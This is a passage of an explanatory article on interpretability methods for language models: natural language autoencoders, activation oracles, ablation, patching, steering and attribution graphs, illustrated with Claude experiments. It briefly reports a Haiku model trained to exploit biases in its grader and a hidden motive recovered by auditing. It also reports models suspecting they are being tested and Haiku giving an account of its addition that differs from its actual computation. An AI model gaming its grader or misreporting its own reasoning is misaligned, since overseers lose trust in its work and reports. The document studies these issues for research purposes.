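During the warm start, the verbalizer also learned what a description should look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 were leading and must have introduced unknown biases. A description saying that the model expects a refusal may partly reflect the kind of thought Opus would attribute to a model.

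The verbalizer's own knowledge is another possible source of error. In one test, the researchers applied an NLA to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. Automated investigators using the NLA could work out this hidden motive without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so some of what it wrote could have come from knowledge already in its weights rather than from the activation. The explanations also varied by layer. Those for a layer just before the middle mentioned the grading system, while those for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

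### The language-switching case

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. Long before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

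In the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka", the apparent cue in the user's message, to "champagne". The descriptions also mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. They suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

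The case is persuasive because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the NLA that the researchers could check. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the switching. The case also shows the advantage of open-ended descriptions, since few people would have thought to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian.

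### Confabulation and how to read a description

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent statements that are false. A description of the state before the painkiller refusal might correctly mention a medical question about doses but add that a nurse asked it, when the text mentioned no nurse.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in the NLA's descriptions that it could check against each text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. General claims were true more often than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

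The researchers also compared the descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

They recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, checking claims about the text against the text itself, and confirming important conclusions by another method. These rules are sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer can make the same mistake about each. The analysis also covers only claims about the input. Nobody can check "the model suspects a trick" by rereading the prompt, so the error rate for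 such claims could be higher or lower.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached this harder kind of claim by changing how likely the model was to think it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged it if the description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

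This supports comparisons between large groups of conversations, but is much weaker evidence about one conversation. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5 per cent of conversations would be flagged by accident. The NLA also missed cases. In one evaluation, the model wrote explicitly that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of tokens right beside that statement didn't mention the suspicion.

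### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions they already know the answers to. For example, they might instruct a model to bring up paradoxes from quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and ask the oracle how that model engages the user, using the instruction as the correct answer.

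A researcher can ask an oracle directly about the feature of interest. Someone explaining the painkiller refusal could ask whether the model represented the user as being at risk, whereas an NLA's description might never mention risk. But researchers train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know, and they usually don't know what a model was representing when it refused.

The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. An oracle asked "Was the model worried about an overdose?" may answer "yes" because of the wording alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, slightly rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to get past an electronic lock, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on only a single, narrow set of questions, so better-trained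 ones may make fewer such mistakes. An NLA produces its description without being asked a question, so a mention of overdose there would be stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes".

The Jacobian lens leaves less room for fabrication because it is a fixed calculation and doesn't use a model to write sentences. The words it produces can still mislead, but it can't add a false explanation of how they are connected.

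### What a good reconstruction proves

A description can be false even when the reconstruction error is low, because a low error shows only that the description contains enough information for the reconstructor to find roughly the right vector. Suppose a model has only two states, one for questions about painkillers and one for questions about fertiliser. The verbalizer could describe the first as "a question about whisky" and the second as "a question about bridges". Once the reconstructor had learned which phrase went with which state, it would rebuild both states perfectly from these false descriptions.

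*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that reconstruction rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the loss does not require a description to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

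The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text and not in its exact wording. But this test can't detect descriptions that are consistently false. If the verbalizer always wrote "whisky" in place of the painkiller, "An enquiry concerning whisky" would lead the reconstructor to the painkiller state just as well as the original phrase. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's earlier style of text keep descriptions close to the truth.

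Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Telling 1,000 things apart takes only about ten yes-or-no distinctions, so a description can be enough to identify an activation even if most of its details are wrong. Simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the descriptions did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites these results as the earliest evidence that the training identifies activations without describing them. Chalnev also took the high retrieval score mainly as a sign that the cycle of describing and rebuilding worked.

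*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims by reversing them. It scores a reconstruction by its cosine with the original activation, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance gives a cosine of 0.6 and the reconstruction reaches 0.9, the score is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. If changing "the user is at risk" to "the user is not at risk" lowers the cosine to 0.8, the score drops to 0.5, so the reconstruction depends on that claim. But the paper also found false claims that the reconstruction depended on, just as it would depend on "whisky" in the two-state example. Testing whether a claim affects the reconstruction therefore doesn't establish whether it is true, which needs a separate test.

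### Independent tests on models with a secret

Researchers can more easily test whether a description is true when they have put a known fact into the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. It applied verbalizers trained for the original models, with no further training. The descriptions named the secret word at only 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, so someone who read a single position would usually miss it.

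These results also bear on the text inversion objection, that a verbalizer may simply infer the nearby text from the activation and rewrite it. The models never said the secret word, so copying their text wouldn't reveal it. But a verbalizer might still guess "moon" from hints about tides and night, as a person could from the text alone.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret. If both models process the same text, subtraction should remove much of what the text contributes. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models, and training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen.

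They also found that an NLA usually works on a lightly retrained version of its original model, and that reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. But when the researchers built vectors by analogy, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A researcher could similarly take the state behind the painkiller refusal and subtract the state for a medical question that the model does answer. The secret-word results make this worth trying, but they concern differences between models, and differences between prompts may be harder to describe accurately.

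## Testing whether the located state caused the output

A correct description of a state doesn't explain an output if the model didn't use the described property to produce it. To show that the model used the property, a researcher has to change the state, or compare it with a state from another run, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

A standard example is a rhyming couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the newline token after "grab it", before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Their explanation is that the state at the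 newline contained a planned rhyme, and that the model wrote the second line to end with it. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their dictionary lacked the right latents.

### Correlation

If a classifier can predict the last word of a couplet from the model's state at the newline after the first line, that is weak evidence that the model had planned that word. The classifier may only be detecting the sound of the first line's ending, "grab it", which narrows down the possible rhymes whether or not the model has chosen one. According to Sharkey and colleagues, one limit of such classifiers is that they detect correlations rather than causal variables.

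The state at the newline depends only on the text so far, so it is the same whether the second line goes on to end in "rabbit" or "habit". Sampling many second lines for the same first line therefore wouldn't help test whether the state caused the ending. A better test would use first lines that share a rhyme sound but lead to different endings. Even then, the subject of the first line could make the ending predictable without the model having planned it.

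### Ablation and backup routes

Ablation removes part of a state to see what changes. To ablate a direction v of length 1, a researcher subtracts the state's component along it:

h ← h − (h·v)v

Setting the reading along v to zero may not be neutral. If the reading is between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text, zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and the output may change because the state is unusual rather than because information is missing. Setting the reading to its average, 5, reduces this problem.

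Lindsey and colleagues set latents to negative multiples of their original strengths. This is a stronger edit than plain ablation, which would leave behind any information about "rabbit" that the dictionary had missed. But a latent's strength is never negative in an ordinary run, so the edit also creates unusual states. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the newline, the model shifted towards ending the line with "habit". It also replaced its prediction of "like", an earlier word in the line, with one that suited the new ending. This is good evidence that the plan affected the wording of the line as well as its last word.

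If ablating a state doesn't change the output, the state may still have contributed to it. Suppose two routes through a model each add 3 to the score for "rabbit", and any score above 2 makes it the top word. Removing either route leaves a score of 3, so the output stays the same, and someone who tested the routes one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Later layers can also make up for a missing contribution. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in Haiku, which completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" both through "Texas" and by a shortcut that skipped that step.

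Ablation can also make parts seem necessary when they are not, because removing almost any large part of a model does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare removing the chosen parts with removing randomly selected parts of the same number and type. If accuracy is normally 90 per cent, and falls to 20 per cent without the chosen parts and 60 per cent without the random ones, their measure of necessity is (60 − 20) / 90, or 0.44.

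### Patching in activations from another run

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Researchers usually choose two prompts that differ as little as possible except in the property of interest. For the couplet, the second prompt could be a poem in which the model plans to end on "green".

Copying a "green" state into the rabbit poem tests whether the original state was necessary for "rabbit", while copying the rabbit state into the other poem tests whether it is sufficient to produce "rabbit" there. In the example with two routes, replacing one route's contribution to "rabbit" with its value from a run without the word would change nothing, because the other route is enough. Copying the original contribution into the run without "rabbit" would raise the score to 3 and produce the word. Testing both directions can therefore reveal a backup route that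 ablation misses.

Patched values come from a real run, so they avoid strengths the model could not produce. But a whole state carries much more than the planned word, such as the poem's subject and rhythm, and any of this could cause the change in output. Patching may also create a combination that no real text would produce, such as a newline state from one poem after the words of another.

Lindsey and colleagues made a narrower edit to the rabbit poem, activating a "green" latent they had found in a different poem and suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". They tried this at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only at the newline. This counts against the simpler explanation that the edit just makes the model more likely to output "green" next, because then it should have worked best immediately before the last word.

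The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Many of these lines no longer rhymed. After a line that ended in "Claude", for example, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes ends in "a timid hare" rather than "rabbit", so the 70 per cent figure may be slightly too high.

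Some edits work only at strengths that the model never reaches by itself. In one experiment, researchers made Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms by activating "synonym" latents at six times their strength in a real request for a synonym. The edit began to work at about four times the normal strength. This shows that the latents can change the output, but not that they do so at their normal strength.

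### Steering the couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Steering adds a chosen vector to the state, so the vector doesn't have to come from another run. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to repeat the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, with a natural language autoencoder in place of latents. The verbalizer's description of the newline state misquoted the poem but repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the rhyme, they took four steps:

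1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors.
3. They subtracted the original vector from the edited one to get a difference, Δ. Any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out.
4. They added Δ to the model's real state, only at the newline and only at the layer that the autoencoder was trained on:

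h ← h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the state's length. At α = 0.5, adding a vector perpendicular to the state would turn the state by about 27 degrees.

At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fewer than 80 per cent of the lines ended in either word, and some were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the overall success rate at roughly 50 per cent.

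They suggest that the failures may have occurred because the plan has its main effect at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor reproduced it imperfectly. Another of their experiments supports the first explanation. They replaced the whole newline state with the vector for the edited description, rescaled to the original length, instead of adding Δ. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose autoencoder was trained at the layer where the 2025 team had located the planning. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the two models and their autoencoders differ in other ways.

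The failed replacement also raises a question about the successful steering. The formula discards Δ's length, so steering may push the state much further than the distance between planning a rabbit and planning a mouse. Suppose the two reconstructions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The distance between them is 0.2, and steering at α = 0.5 would push the state two and a half times as far.

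Steering can also change the output in an unintended way. The added vector might act like an earlier mention of a mouse, which could influence later tokens without any change of plan. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how easily any large change removes "rabbit", though random vectors would be unlikely to produce "mouse". Steering at other tokens, as the 2025 team did, would test whether the newline has a special role. The results support Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' modest claim that edits to a description can have roughly the kind of causal effect that edits to SAE latents sometimes have.

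### Attribution graphs

The tests so far show whether a state affects the output, but not the steps in between. An attribution graph is a diagram of those steps for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This is a dictionary similar to an SAE's, but its latents reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku had 30 million latents.
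2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed. Keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run.
3. Calculate how much each latent contributes to every later one. With attention and normalisation fixed, the contributions simply add up, and each equals the earlier latent's strength times the weight that connects the two.
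4. Remove the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

In an invented example, a rhyme latent has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the "rabbit" latent, so it contributes 1. A "carrot" latent contributes 0.6 and the error terms contribute 0.4, so the rhyme latent accounts for half of the total of 2. In the real graph for the couplet, latents active at "it" activated rhyme latents, which activated the "rabbit" and "habit" latents at the newline. These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The idea for the suppression and injection experiments described above came from this graph.

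The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which have connections to later nodes but none from earlier ones. The graph therefore doesn't show what information the model used there or where it came from. In one case, a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents. The LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* says that error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or rare prompts.

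Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model moved information between tokens, although the graph shows what information it moved. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the tokens after "(B)" without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, so if a model gave a dangerous painkiller dose because something had suppressed its refusal latents, the graph wouldn't show those latents.

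Even a graph that looks complete may show the wrong steps. As with an SAE's remainder, adding the error terms guarantees that the modified model's output matches the original's, even if the two models compute it differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that penalties favouring few active latents can lead a transcoder to replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that still predicts the behaviour correctly.

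Researchers therefore need to test a graph by editing latents, but some of these tests are weaker than they look. The usual method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Researchers also tend to choose the layer where the edit has the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, which seems right because these changes don't depend on the graph.

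The published case studies of attribution graphs come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the researchers found the graphs satisfying, so the method will probably fail more often than not on outputs chosen for other reasons. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models. Graphs can also be useful without providing a full explanation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier to detect reasoning errors from the structure of graphs, then corrected faulty reasoning by editing individual latents chosen using that analysis.

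### The model's own account of an addition

Asking the model how it reached an answer takes much less work than tracing a graph, but its account can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph showed a different method from the one Haiku described. One route estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The team found the same latents when it traced the answer in the conversation where Haiku gave its account.

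Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes separately. When they inhibited the latents for the final 6, the route for the last digit weakened while the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer would be expected if the model kept the estimate but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they inhibited the latents for the final 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the explanation is only approximately right.

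Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and this training doesn't require what it says to match its own calculation. Similarly, if a model says it declined to give a painkiller dose because of the risk of overdose, that explanation is another output, not a reading of the internal state that produced the refusal.

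### Whether a circuit applies beyond one prompt

Researchers often want to explain how a model does a task, not just how it produced one answer. They call the set of parts responsible for a behaviour a circuit. Li and Subramani tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others (specificity).

One study tested five models with about 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored the model's parts with two fast approximations of patching, called EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set these parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did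 all this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual neurons.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

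Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Removing the circuit for one task damaged performance on the other tasks nearly as much as on its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. It would be true of almost any answer that it depended on these blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tried SAE latents, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

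The circuit found also depended heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means no parts in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Two researchers could therefore find quite different circuits for the same behaviour and each show that removing theirs impairs that behaviour.

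An explanation of a single output does not need consistency across prompts, because the model may have used parts that it rarely uses for other prompts. It still needs specificity, so for the painkiller refusal, a researcher should check that ablating the proposed parts changes the refusal more than it changes answers to unrelated questions.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, each needing its own evidence. A higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones. The table below grades, at each level, the claim that the state at the newline contained a planned rhyme. The Haiku column combines the 2025 experiments with the later replacement test.

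| Level | What researchers must show | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The state carries some information about the feature | Yes | Probably |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately | Not shown | Not shown |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | Not shown | Not shown |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the state | Partly | Unclear |
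| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the output by the claimed route | Yes, in most poems tested | Partly |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results that researchers didn't use to build it | Partly | Not shown |

The couplet explanation does better at level 5 than at levels 2 and 3. Injecting a planned word changed the endings of most of the poems tested, but latents for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined, which is well short of accurate reading. The experiments also don't show that the "rabbit" latents match the model's own unit. The vector for Opus isn't a single feature, because it combines changes from rabbit to mouse, habit to house and carrots to cheese.

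Level 4 is graded unclear because of the failed replacement. Opus's output didn't change when a reconstruction made from a description of a mouse replaced its newline state. Unchanged output would normally count as a success, but with this description it suggests that the rhyme didn't depend much on this state at this layer. It is therefore little evidence of how good the reconstruction was.

The evidence for Haiku partly meets level 6 because the injections worked in new poems and suppressing "rabbit" changed an earlier word in the line. Fully meeting it would require predicting which poems the injection fails in and how strong it has to be. For Opus, the most useful next experiment would be to train autoencoders at several layers and repeat the replacement at each. If the plan is in the newline state, the replacement should change the output from "rabbit" to "mouse" in at least one layer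 without having to be amplified.
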